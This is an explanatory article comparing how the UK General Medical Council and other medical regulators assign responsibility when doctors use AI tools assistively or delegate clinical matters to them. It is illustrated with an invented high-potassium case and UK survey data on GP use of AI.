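# Assistive and delegated clinical use of AI in professional guidance for doctors

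## Medical regulators, clinical AI and the meaning of delegation

Doctors in the UK use artificial intelligence (AI) to write up consultations, assess patients for stroke, check prescriptions for drug conflicts and decide which patients to see first. The General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the register of doctors entitled to practise, does not forbid any of these uses and holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with such tools. This rule is simple to apply when a doctor reads the software's output, considers the patient and decides. It is harder to apply when a doctor approves forty drafts between appointments, and harder still when the software acts without a doctor checking its output.

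In assistive use, AI informs or prepares a clinical decision that a clinician then makes. In delegated use, the AI's output settles a clinical matter without a clinician forming a judgement on it. The GMC's advice on AI contains neither term, but the distinction follows from its general expectations of doctors. Its rules on handing work to other people are the natural place to start.

### Who governs what

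The GMC governs people, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) governs products, and employers decide which products their staff use.

The GMC sets out its standards in *Good medical practice* and investigates doctors who may have fallen seriously short of them. At the end of this fitness to practise process, a tribunal can restrict a doctor's work or strike the doctor off the register. The GMC tells doctors that not every departure from its standards counts as serious. *Health Services*, a written answer to a parliamentary question by the health minister Karin Smyth (2026), describes the GMC as independent of the government and directly accountable to Parliament. The Professional Standards Authority (2026) audits the ten bodies that regulate health professionals by law, including the GMC.

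In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, a page of questions and answers for doctors, the GMC says it has no role in approving technology and points to the MHRA, the Department of Health and Social Care agency that regulates medicines and medical devices. Software can count as a medical device, depending largely on the purpose its maker declares. AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the MHRA does not treat a scribe as a device if the maker intends it solely to transcribe, summarise the conversation, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review.

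Such a scribe falls outside device regulation because a clinician is expected to review its output, while the GMC leaves the quality of the product to others. If the review is cursory, perhaps nobody outside the company has checked what goes into the patient's record. Software that does count as a device may also get little scrutiny, because makers place many AI products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, on their own declaration. Some of these products may need more oversight before anyone deploys them.

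Employers fill part of the gap. An NHS trust or GP practice buys the tool, sets it up, trains staff and decides who may use it for what. The GMC recognises that not all doctors are involved in developing or buying AI. It expects whoever created, tested or updated a tool, whether developer, employer or doctor, to remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use. This division of labour assumes that the employer introduced the tool, which is often not the case.

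### Delegation between people

Doctors hand work to other people all day, and the GMC has detailed rules for it. The current version, the GMC's *Delegation and referral* (2024), took effect on 30 January 2024. To delegate, by the definition in *Delegation and referral*, is to ask a colleague to take responsibility for providing care or treatment on one's behalf. (Referral is the separate act of arranging for another professional or service to take over some or all of a patient's care.)

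A doctor who delegates a task must be confident that the colleague has the knowledge, skills and training to do it, or will be adequately supervised. The doctor must also give clear instructions and pass on the relevant history, and should check that the colleague understands the task and knows when to call for help. The colleague must understand the request, be able to carry it out and know enough about the patient, which may mean reading the notes. A colleague who begins to doubt that they can do the task safely must seek help or ask someone more experienced to take over. The patient should be told that somebody else will provide part of their care, and why.

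Accountability, the duty to explain and answer for a decision to a regulator, employer or patient, is divided in the same way. The delegating doctor answers for the decision to delegate, the instructions and the steps taken to keep the patient safe. A consultant or other clinician with overall responsibility for the patient also keeps that responsibility. But a doctor who has followed the guidance is not accountable for what the colleague does or fails to do. The colleague answers for how they carry out the task or, in the GMC's narrower wording, for the steps they take "to prioritise patient safety".

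In 2024 a dispute over physician associates strained this arrangement. Physician associates examine patients and help with diagnosis under a doctor's supervision but are not doctors, and many doctors feared that they would be blamed for an associate's mistakes. Charlie Massey, the GMC's chief executive, replied in *An update*, an open letter to NHS leaders, that doctors are not accountable for the decisions and actions of associates, provided the doctors have delegated in line with the guidance. Lowden (2024) reported the letter on 6 June in *Doctors 'not accountable' for decisions and actions of associates, says GMC*.

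Associates were not yet on any statutory register at that date, because the GMC was not due to start regulating them until that December. So registration cannot be a strict condition of delegating. The GMC says that doctors will "usually" delegate to a registered colleague, and it accepts a voluntary register, or a colleague's role, grade and training, as some reassurance. The rules do require a person to take on the task.

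Massey's letter also dealt with a 2017 tribunal case that doctors had shared online as proof that they would be punished for an associate's errors. The tribunal did find that the doctor had failed to supervise an associate's review of a patient. The main failure, though, was that the doctor did not see the patient urgently and in person, and delegation does not excuse a doctor from a task they had to do personally.

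The reassurance did not satisfy the Doctors' Association UK. When the GMC issued further guidance on supervising associates in 2025, the association objected in *Patient safety fears despite GMC guidance for supervision of physician associates* (2025) that supervisors would still be responsible and accountable for patients' care. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing accountability to the regulator with liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Courts decide liability, and a regulator's letter does not settle it. The GMC's earlier guidance, *Delegation and referral* (2013), was more careful about this distinction. It stated that doctors were "not accountable to the GMC" for the actions of those to whom they delegated, whereas the current text drops the words "to the GMC".

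When a doctor delegates to software instead of a colleague, only half of this scheme applies. The doctor can still answer for choosing the tool and for the instructions it received, but nobody has accepted the task. Software has no registration to lose and no duty to put the patient first. Its makers may have built it to flag uncertain cases, which is useful, but no registered professional has promised that it will. The GMC has no authority over most people at the company that sells it. A doctor who delegates properly to a colleague is also released from some accountability, but the GMC's advice on AI offers no equivalent release and leaves doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using it.

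### The AI that doctors use

Scribes are the most visible kind of clinical AI. They spread quickly enough that HSSIB, which investigates safety in the NHS in England, has opened an investigation into their use in hospitals. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), interim chief executive Rosie Benneyworth said the technology was accelerating while its safety implications were "not fully understood".

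Decision support covers software that marks a possible tumour on a scan, warns that two drugs conflict or estimates a patient's risk. Triage tools sort patients by urgency, which affects who waits. General-purpose chatbots can perform many tasks, including suggesting a diagnosis. An autonomous system is designed and authorised to act on a clinical matter without a clinician reviewing the individual case.

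The GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* describes interviews with doctors that the GMC commissioned. The researchers found that decision support came through the workplace, while doctors often took up generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request) on their own. Many of the doctors were also unsure which of their tools counted as AI, which is a problem for any survey that asks doctors whether they use it.

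The best independent figures cover general practitioners. Of the 2,108 GPs who answered a 2025 survey by the Nuffield Trust and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), 28% used AI tools in their clinical practice, according to the trust's *How are GPs using AI?* This includes 13% who used only tools their practice supplied, 11% who used only tools they had obtained themselves and 4% who used both. More than half of the users therefore relied at least partly on tools their practice had not provided. The RCGP's page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that, among those who specified a use, 57% named documentation and note-taking and 45% named professional development. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using an AI scribe in August 2025, while 39% meant to start soon and 46% had no plans to.

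Some GPs use generative AI for diagnosis and treatment as well as note-taking. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence*, a survey from January 2025, found that a quarter of 1,005 GPs used it in clinical practice. Of these, 27%, or about one in fifteen of all the GPs surveyed, used it to suggest possible diagnoses, and 24% used it for treatment options. Few had institutional backing: 95% had no professional training in these tools, and 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use them, though only 3% said their employer had prohibited it.

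The newest figure is far higher. *Nine in 10 NHS staff use AI in their work, survey says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 10% of 1,000 NHS professionals polled in August 2026 had never used AI in a clinical setting. But the poll needs careful reading, because Heidi, a company that sells a scribe, paid for it, and it covered nurses, pharmacists and other staff as well as doctors. "Ever used" is also a much looser test than "currently use", and only a third said that they used AI often. Still, use has almost certainly grown since the GP surveys of 2025. In the United States, American Medical Association surveys found that the share of physicians using AI in their practices rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026 (*AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 2026). The Alan Turing Institute's figure of 29% of UK doctors, from a survey published in 2024, is now out of date.

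Asked what regulators and policymakers should prioritise, the staff in the Heidi poll most often chose clear accountability when AI contributes to clinical decisions (35%).

### One blood result, four ways

An invented case helps show the difference between assistive and delegated use of AI. A GP receives a blood result for a 74-year-old man. His potassium is 6.1 millimoles per litre, where the usual upper limit is a little over 5. High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill. The reading can also be falsely high, because blood cells leak potassium if the sample is damaged or sits too long before testing. The man takes ramipril for his blood pressure, and a hospital clinic has recently added spironolactone. Both drugs raise potassium. The GP has to decide how soon to repeat the test, whether to stop a drug and whether the man needs to go to hospital today.

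Suppose the AI only summarises. Above the test result it writes "potassium 6.1, up from 4.9 in the spring, takes ramipril". The GP opens the record, finds a clinic letter showing that the patient also takes spironolactone, which the summary left out, and rings the patient. This is assistive use because the GP made the decision. The summary could still have done harm, because a GP who trusted it would have judged the case without knowing about the spironolactone.

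Now the AI also suggests repeating the test in two weeks because the sample was probably spoiled. The use is still assistive if the GP weighs the suggestion and reaches her own view. But she sees an answer before she has looked at the question, and she must find a reason if she wants to disagree.

In the third version, the AI drafts a message telling the patient that his potassium is slightly raised and he should book another test within a fortnight. The GP presses "approve". Whether this is assistive depends on what she did before pressing it. One GP has checked the drugs, the kidney function and the earlier results, and would change the draft if it were wrong, as it is here. Another is clearing forty drafts before afternoon surgery and reads only the first line of each. The computer log records the same thing for both, an approval by a doctor at 13.42. But the second GP formed no judgement,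 so this use is delegated. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, describes this situation as one in which a person stays "nominally responsible" for a decision that the system has in practice already shaped or settled.

In the last version, the AI sends the message itself, and the GP sees it later, if at all, as an entry in the record. This is clearly delegated use. It is also autonomous AI in the sense given above if the maker designed the product to handle potassium results on its own and a regulator authorised it for that. If somebody at the practice ticked "send automatically" in a product sold for drafting, it is not autonomous AI in that sense, and no one authorised the delegation.

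Suppose the man waits the two weeks, keeps taking both tablets and collapses. If the AI only summarised or suggested, the GP is responsible for what she decided. If she approved the draft, she is responsible for it whether or not she read it, because she chose to approve it. If the software sent the message on its own, she made no decision about this patient. A rule that makes doctors responsible for their decisions would then cover only the earlier decision to switch the feature on, which someone else may have made.

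If she had passed the result to the practice pharmacist instead, the delegation guidance would set out each person's responsibilities. She would be accountable for choosing the pharmacist and for what she told him. He would have to read the notes, ask for help if the task was beyond his competence, and answer to his own regulator for his advice.

### The National Commission

The most important attempt to rework the UK's rules came from the product regulator, the MHRA. On 26 September 2025 it launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body with no statutory powers. Alastair Denniston, an NHS eye consultant, was its chair, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was its deputy chair. According to the MHRA's *Summary minutes first meeting of National Commission*, the commission planned to meet monthly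 until May 2026 and publish by the summer.

The Commission's formal call for evidence drew responses from 761 individuals and organisations, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence*. HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) gives a total of more than 12,000 people, counting polls, workshops and other channels. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), Denniston and Hughes wrote that the people they heard from were now arguing about how to use AI in healthcare rather than whether to. Patients and the public consistently stressed human oversight, meaning a person's ability to check, change or stop what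 an AI system does.

The report appeared on 10 September 2026 with 44 recommendations. The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) gives its central conclusion as that regulation must become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide". "Lifecycle-based" means that regulators would keep monitoring a product after it goes into use instead of relying on a single approval. The Commission's proposals include staged authorisation, under which a new system starts under close supervision and earns wider use, and shared responsibility among makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. Both are relevant to the potassium case because they concern when software may act alone and who is responsible when it does.

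On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This commits it to a programme of work but does not itself change device law or the GMC's standards. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the next steps. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers may update AI devices already in use. In 2027 it will consult on which software counts as a device and in which class, which determines how much scrutiny a scribe or results tool gets before it reaches doctors. A full timetable, naming the body responsible for each recommendation, is due by spring 2027.

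## The view that AI is a tool and the doctor answers for every decision

The GMC's current position, which most medical regulators abroad share, is that AI is a tool like a scanner or a blood test, and that a doctor who uses it answers for whatever she decides.

Regulators seldom argue for this position at length, perhaps because the reasons seem obvious to them. Someone has to explain to a harmed patient what happened, and a regulator needs a person it can question and, in a serious case, stop from practising. If using AI reduced a doctor's responsibility, the doctors who checked its output least would be the least accountable. The position is also easy to administer, because many doctors cannot tell whether a product counts as AI, and their duties are the same either way.

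### The GMC's clauses

The GMC treats AI like other medical devices and expects doctors to use professional judgement in applying its standards to both. Its central clause is that doctors "are responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI". This responsibility applies however good or bad the tool is. If a GP waits two weeks to repeat a potassium test because the software suggested it, the decision is still hers, and the suggestion is at most part of her explanation for it.

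Responsibility for creating, testing and updating a tool stays with whoever did that work, so the GP does not answer for how a company trained its model or for an update that made it worse. The GMC mentions procurement among the activities in which many doctors play no part, but omits it from this list of responsibilities. On a strict reading, the list does not cover the manager who bought the results tool and ticked "send automatically". The GMC probably did not intend the omission.

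Paragraphs 3 and 13 of *Good medical practice* require doctors to recognise the limits of their competence and work within them. The GMC cites these paragraphs for doctors who lack confidence with AI, and warns that they will probably have to take training as the tools spread. This concerns competence with the software, such as knowing that a summary can leave out a drug. Competence in medicine matters at least as much, because a GP who does not know that spironolactone raises potassium will see nothing wrong with a draft that fails to account for it. Pulse's *Doctors increasingly using AI and seeing benefits, finds GMC report* says that local medical committees, which represent GPs, voted for a motion that only a fully trained and suitably experienced doctor can challenge an AI effectively.

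Under paragraph 73, doctors must report adverse incidents involving medical devices. After doctors told the GMC that its guidance could be clearer, the 2024 edition named software, diagnostic tests and digital tools as examples. The GMC counts AI products among them. The duty also covers incidents that could have put someone at risk, so the GP who spots the missing spironolactone in time may still have something to report. It is uncertain whether she must report it, because not all clinical software counts as a medical device and the GMC does not explain whether the duty covers software outside the MHRA's definition.

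A doctor who fears that a system may put patients at risk should follow the GMC's guidance on raising concerns. The advice refers to technology that doctors "are being asked to use", which fits a practice where a manager has introduced the software and set the pace of work. A GP who cannot read forty drafts properly between appointments should tell someone.

These clauses leave a doctor little room to let AI settle a clinical matter, though none of them forbids it. The GP who approves the potassium message after reading one line is fully responsible for a judgement she did not make, and her only explanation is that the software wrote the message. She cannot rely on somebody else's competence, because no colleague has taken on the task. She cannot show that she stayed within her own competence, because she never found out what the message required her to know. She will not report the error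 either, because she did not notice it. A prudent doctor would avoid that position by delegating only what she would be content to defend without having seen it, such as a reminder to book a routine test.

This limit is an inference, and a doctor could contest it by saying that she used her judgement once, when she tested the software on a few hundred old results and found it reliable, and that she will answer for that decision. The GMC's advice does not rule out this defence. The inference also does not cover messages that the software sends by itself, because the GP has decided nothing about them.

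### New Zealand's more explicit version

The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* is firmer on several of these points. The council, which registers the country's doctors, published it on 10 March 2026. The guidance applies to AI in medical devices, AI scribes, and tools that manage clinical in-boxes, which the council included because in-boxes can hold test results. It covers all four versions of the potassium case.

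Before using AI on a patient, a doctor must be satisfied that it is safe, suitable for that patient and clinically justified. She should know whether her digital tools use AI and understand in general terms what they are for and where they fail, though the council does not expect her to be an IT expert.

Its competence rule covers the medicine as well as the software. Doctors should use AI only to support work in which they are already skilled, trained and competent, and only where they can accurately interpret the output for the individual patient. So a GP may use AI to do her ordinary work faster, but not to take on a skin condition she could not otherwise assess. AI may be most useful to doctors who lack the necessary knowledge, for example those working hours from the nearest specialist. The council still restricts their use of it, presumably because they would be the least likely to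 notice a mistake.

The council tells doctors that AI "is not a substitute for your clinical judgement". They should therefore check that any output is accurate and suits the patient before acting on it or putting it in the record. The duty applies "as far as is reasonably practicable". Some qualifier is unavoidable, because no doctor can repeat every measurement that software takes from a scan. But the council does not define the phrase, and a GP with forty drafts to approve could claim that reading the first lines was all that was practicable. Although the council does not say so, the better reading is probably that a doctor should not approve more drafts than she can check, because she must be satisfied that the use is safe before she begins.

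Doctors should record the use of AI wherever it influences a clinical decision. They should also give their reasons if the use is unusual, or if they do not follow an AI recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient. A GP who follows the software's advice to wait two weeks notes that she used it, while a GP who sends the patient to hospital against that advice must also explain why. The explanation would help a later investigation, but writing it makes overruling the software slightly more work, which a GP clearing results before afternoon surgery may notice.

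The council comes closest to an outright ban on delegation when it forbids doctors to use AI to impersonate themselves, including through avatars and chatbots. It says a doctor's registration and practising certificate belong to her as an individual and "cannot be transferred to an AI system". The ban is narrower than that phrase suggests. It applies to software posing as the doctor but does not clearly cover software that sends out a result in the practice's name, and the council allows AI to give patients general health information. The reason for the ban applies more widely, though, because a practising certificate is evidence of one person's training and conduct and gives no assurance about decisions that person took no part in.

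If no employer, institution or professional body has approved a system, the council also requires the doctor to take reasonable steps to assure herself that it is safe and suitable. A rule like this would apply to many British GPs, because they often find their own tools.

### Other regulators

In Australia, Ahpra and the National Boards, including the Medical Board, register health practitioners. Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, last reviewed in August 2024, requires practitioners to "apply human judgment to any output of AI". The device regulator's approval of a product does not reduce that duty. Taken literally, "any output" rules out delegated use, even for trivial matters. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, which does not register doctors, gives more practical instructions. Its *AI Clinical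 Use Guide* (2025) asks clinicians to review output during the consultation or as it ends, while they still remember what the patient said, and to investigate further when the output contradicts their clinical intuition.

Canadian doctors answer to provincial colleges. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA) updated its advice in March 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025) holds doctors accountable even when reliance on AI contributes to harm. It suggests that they tell worried patients, "No matter what the tool says, I am responsible for all of your care." The college adds that failing to use a good tool can also hurt people, a point other regulators tend to neglect. It compares this to a doctor refusing to use a defibrillator on a patient in cardiac arrest. If AI ever becomes that clearly beneficial, doctors will have to answer for ignoring it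 as well as for trusting it.

The Malaysian Medical Council issued its guideline in January 2025. Sara Jamieson, an adviser at Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, describes it in *AI in healthcare* (Jamieson, 2026). Under the guideline, doctors remain responsible for their clinical decisions and should use only AI in which they can have "reasonable confidence". One test is whether liability is clear, and a doctor who applied it strictly might find few products that pass.

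The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the national body for the boards that license American doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in April 2024. As JD Supra notes, the report is not binding, but the committee behind it included members of nine boards that can discipline doctors. In a passage that Law360 quotes, the federation makes doctors responsible for the accuracy of their conclusions "as with any other tool". It also expects AI to replace up to 80% of doctors' current tasks, while clinical decision-making remains their key professional responsibility. If both are right, doctors will be responsible for decisions based mostly on work that AI did.

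The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations with no power over individual doctors, has written the most ambitious and least consistent text. The WMA (2025) adopted a "physician-in-the-loop" principle, under which a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect a patient's care. Yet in the preamble it accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability. These positions conflict, because an output that a physician must review before use is not produced and used independently in the sense that matters here. The WMA also warns that "delegation of tasks to AI" must not erode doctors' skills, so it assumes that some delegation will happen.

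The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), the UK's pharmacy regulator, oversees people who will often use the same software as doctors. In a position statement reported in Pharmacy Business' *Pharmacists should use professional judgement while using AI*, the GPhC says pharmacists and pharmacy technicians remain personally accountable for their decisions and tells them to review AI output for errors and bias.

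| Point | GMC | Medical Council of New Zealand | Other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Doctors answer for decisions they take with AI; developers and employers answer for creating, testing and updating it | Doctors answer for all their clinical decisions and actions | CPSA: full accountability, even when reliance on AI contributes to harm. WMA: final responsibility lies with the physician, but legal liability is shared. Malaysia, per Jamieson, and GPhC, per Pharmacy Business: the professional stays responsible |
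| Checking | General duty of professional judgement | Check any output as far as reasonably practicable | Ahpra: human judgement on any output. CPSA: review and verify. WMA: a physician reviews all output before it shapes care. FSMB, per Law360: ensure that conclusions are accurate |
| Competence | Work within one's limits and keep up to date | Use AI only where already competent and able to interpret the output | Ahpra: understand the tool's intended use and limitations. Malaysia, per Jamieson: keep the skills to take over if the technology fails. GPhC, per Pharmacy Business: train in the tool |
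| Record-keeping | No rule specific to AI | Note AI use that influences a decision | CPSA: document how and when AI is used. Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care: label records made with AI |
| When doctor and AI disagree | No rule specific to AI | Record the reasons for not following the AI if the implications are significant | Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care: investigate further. Malaysia, per Jamieson: explain both views to the patient and agree a way forward. WMA: doctors must be able to question and override |

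The bodies agree that the doctor is responsible for the decision, but they differ most on what she should do when she disagrees with the AI. In the potassium case, the Australian advice would have the GP recheck the notes, where she would find the clinic letter. The Malaysian advice would have her tell the patient that the software suggested waiting and explain why she disagrees. Both are more useful to her than being reminded that she is responsible.

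The College of Physiotherapists of Ontario, a regulator outside medicine, tells its members to approach AI much as they would supervise students or assistants, for whose involvement in care they are ultimately accountable. In one respect this is a better guide than comparing AI with a device, because a student, unlike a thermometer, might recommend waiting two weeks. Any supervisor would know to ask for the reasons, look at the patient, and check more closely while the student is new. The comparison is misleading in another respect, because a student can be embarrassed, learns from correction and hopes to join a professional register.

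### What doctors say they do when they disagree with AI

Doctors seem to have absorbed the rule. For the GMC's *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*, the agency Community Research interviewed 17 doctors between August and October 2024. Seven were GPs, and others worked in fields such as radiology and emergency medicine. All had taken part in an earlier Alan Turing Institute survey and had used AI in the previous year, and all but one still used it. The interviewers asked how they used AI, what risks they saw, what they thought their professional responsibilities were and what training they needed.

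The doctors regarded AI as an "assistive tool" and accepted responsibility for every decision it informed. They were confident about overriding it, and some did so often. One GP said it was fine to disagree with the software's advice, because it had at least prompted them to consider the question and so became part of their own mental checklist. Others in general practice said each doctor chose their own threshold for paying attention to the output. Some doctors doubted that decision support saved time, because they did not trust its accuracy and spent longer checking the results.

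The Turing survey, which covered nearly 1,000 doctors, is consistent with this view. According to Pulse, only 1% said they would follow an AI system's recommendation if they disagreed with it.

These findings are reassuring about doctors' attitudes but are much weaker evidence of how they behave. The seventeen AI users who agreed to an interview are not a cross-section of the profession, and they were describing their own conduct to researchers hired by their regulator. The 1% figure has a deeper problem because the question covers only cases where the doctor disagrees with the software. The GP who approves forty drafts unread could truthfully say that she overrides the software whenever she disagrees with it, but she seldom disagrees because she seldom forms a view of her own. Frequent overriding is also hard to interpret. It may mean that doctors are alert, that the software is poor, or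 that doctors have learned to dismiss its warnings out of habit.

The interviewees were sure that they understood their responsibilities, but they still wanted regulators to clarify them. A doctor can be certain that she will be blamed for a mistake without knowing what she must do to avoid being at fault. Doctors in general were less confident. Healthcare Management's *Majority of doctors using AI are optimistic about its benefits* reports that nearly 70% of respondents to the Turing survey had not received adequate training to understand their professional responsibilities when using AI.

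### Whether restating old duties helps

Critics can accept the regulators' whole position and still find it unhelpful. The GP with forty drafts knows that she is responsible. She wants to know how closely to read them, whether she may skim the normal results, and how much weight to give the software, which is usually right, when it contradicts her. The GMC does not answer these questions. It tells doctors that it cannot decide individual situations for them and that its guidance is "a high-level framework". Regulators have also noticed the gap. *Who is responsible?* (2026), from the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), reports that participants at a workshop run by the University of Bristol and the PSA were still asking how far professionals should rely on, question or ignore an AI recommendation.

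There is some evidence that doctors are struggling. Blease (2025) analysed comments that British GPs added to a survey about generative AI and found a persistent lack of understanding and training two years after the tools became widely available. The GPs who chose to comment were more likely than other respondents to have used the tools in practice, so understanding and training could well be worse among GPs at large. But a shortage of training does not prove that the GMC's advice is at fault, because employers could train doctors well under the existing rules and mostly have not.

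Regulators reply that general principles outlast particular tools. In April 2026 the PSA (2026) advised that guidance should start by helping professionals apply their existing standards to AI, without inventing wholly new ethical principles. Canadian guidance provides good evidence for this. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia last revised its *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (CPSBC, 2024) in April 2026, but the preamble still gives "Bard AI" as an example of a publicly available tool, a name Google dropped two months before the guideline first took effect. Ontario's college wrote advice on AI scribes alone and had to replace it in 2025 with a document that also covers intake, triage and clinical decisions, as CPSO Dialogue's *New Advice Document Supports Expanded Use of AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) explains. CPSA's *Updated Advice to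 the Profession* (2026) announced a new title and a wider scope for Alberta's advice, which had been about AI-generated patient records.

The Australian commission warns that a software update can give a scribe new functions without anyone telling the doctor, and that a scribe becomes a medical device if it starts recommending tests or treatments. Rules written for note-taking software would then apply to software that gives clinical advice.

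Statements about the law are as risky to include in guidance as product names. Alberta's college tells doctors that AI is currently unregulated in Canada. British Columbia's college tells them that the federal health department oversees medical devices that use AI, and that they may use only machine-learning devices it has approved. A doctor who moved between the two provinces might reasonably be unsure whether AI is regulated.

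So the regulators are right not to write rules for particular products, but they should still describe the conduct they expect. In the British Columbia guideline, only the name of a chatbot and the background on legislation have aged badly. The instruction that doctors must be capable of judging whether a result is clinically appropriate still applies. New Zealand's guidance names no product, yet it sets out what a doctor should check, when to record her use of AI and when to write down her reasons. In Ontario, CPSO's *Advice to the Profession* (2025) leaves the core expectations of doctors unchanged and adds that care should always reflect the physician's own recommendations. A GP who approves a draft without forming a view would fall short of that standard, whatever software she used.

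The GMC could at least tell doctors not to approve a message they have not read, and to match the depth of their checking to the harm a mistake could do. Both rules would still apply if the products changed. The GMC might answer that it regulates psychiatrists, surgeons and radiologists as well as GPs, and that employers and medical royal colleges are better placed to supply the detail for each. That would be sensible if they were supplying it, but so few GPs have been trained in generative AI that many doctors are probably working from the general rule alone.

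A clearer rule would not give doctors more time to follow it. In the GMC's *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients*, doctors named AI among the improvements that had helped them give good care, but 41% reported difficulty providing the level of care they would like. If a practice buys software to save its doctors' time and then fills that time with more appointments, it makes careful checking harder.

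### The joint statement of September 2026

On 17 September 2026, a week after the National Commission reported, the UK's professional regulators signed a statement of intent that committed them to developing shared principles for "safe, ethical and effective use of AI" (PSA, 2026). The signatories were the PSA, the ten regulators it oversees and an alliance representing 28 accredited registers, which are voluntary registers for occupations without a statutory regulator. Together they cover doctors, nurses, midwives, pharmacists, dentists, social workers and many others.

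The signatories made a modest commitment to "high-level principles", as quoted by Bone (2026) in *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*. The GMC also describes its existing framework as "high-level". ICT&health's *UK health regulators unite on professional use of AI* reported the next day that the signatories had not yet published any principles, and that the practical requirements for each profession were still to be worked out. The PSA lists over-reliance on technology and the erosion of professional judgement among the risks. If the principles address these two risks directly, they will have to explain, to some extent, what a proper review of AI output involves, which the GMC has so far left each doctor to decide.

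Common principles would help most where professions share a patient. If the GP passes the potassium result to the practice pharmacist and both use the same software, the patient could expect both to take the same care over its output. But the regulators would still have different powers. The GPhC regulates pharmacies as well as the people who work in them, and its inspectors will look for evidence that owners have vetted their AI tools, trained their staff and monitored how the tools perform. The GMC has no inspectors for GP practices, so the principles would apply there mainly through the doctors.

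## The view that some clinical judgements must stay with humans

The General Medical Council (GMC) lets doctors use AI for almost anything they are prepared to take responsibility for. A stricter view, which several legislatures have written into law, is that humans should make certain judgements even when a doctor would willingly delegate them to software that is usually right.

### The case for a human decision

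The potassium result is a weak example for this view. It has a right answer, and the man probably does not mind who finds it as long as someone does in time. Suppose instead that his kidneys fail two years later. He could start dialysis, which might lengthen his life but would take up much of three days a week, or he could stay at home and have only his symptoms treated. An AI system might predict his survival on either course better than any kidney specialist, but the right choice would still depend on how much he would give up for the extra months.

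Many patients do not know what they want from treatment until they have talked it through. A doctor who knows a patient deciding whether to start dialysis may remember that he nursed his wife through a long illness, and ask whether that is on his mind. She can tell him which of the predicted figures she doubts, and what she will do for him if he starts dialysis and hates it. If this conversation is part of the judgement, software that predicts perfectly but leaves the conversation out covers only part of it.

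Somebody must be able to explain a clinical decision afterwards. If a patient's daughter asks why nobody offered her father dialysis, a doctor who approved the software's recommendation without reading it can only repeat the software's reasons. The GMC would hold that doctor responsible. Under the stricter view that some judgements must stay with humans, the person who answers for the decision must also have made it.

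The case for keeping a judgement with humans is strongest where a clinician overrules the patient. In England, two doctors must normally recommend detention before a hospital can hold someone for assessment under the Mental Health Act. Accuracy matters as much here as elsewhere, but a person about to lose their liberty can also reasonably insist that another human has met them, concluded that they should be detained and can answer questions about that decision.

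### Laws that reserve a judgement

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), in force since 1 August 2025, covers therapy, which it defines as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration, such as booking appointments and billing. They may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes keeping therapy notes, looking for trends in anonymised data and finding other services for a client. The therapist remains fully responsible for both uses, and needs the client's written consent before using AI for supplementary support if the session is recorded or transcribed.

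A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with a client, including by reassuring someone in distress. AI may draft recommendations and treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. After a hearing, the state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

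A therapist may therefore let AI write an entire treatment plan and then approve it, but may not let AI comfort the client, even with excellent software and a willing client. The legislature apparently thought the relationship needed more protection than the plan. But it did not define "review", so a therapist who approved plans the way the GP approves her forty drafts might claim to have complied.

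The Illinois General Assembly also left physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so the Act's limits on how professionals use AI do not apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the Act would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, since it allows only licensed professionals to do so, but the legislature can hardly have meant that. Another exemption covers self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. It may also permit general-purpose chatbots that people confide in.

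*Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (National Law Review, 2025) quotes a statement that the Illinois law aims to shield patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" and to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. If a regulator tested a product and found it good, the first aim would be a weaker reason for the law. Protecting jobs would still be a reason, but one that serves therapists rather than their clients.

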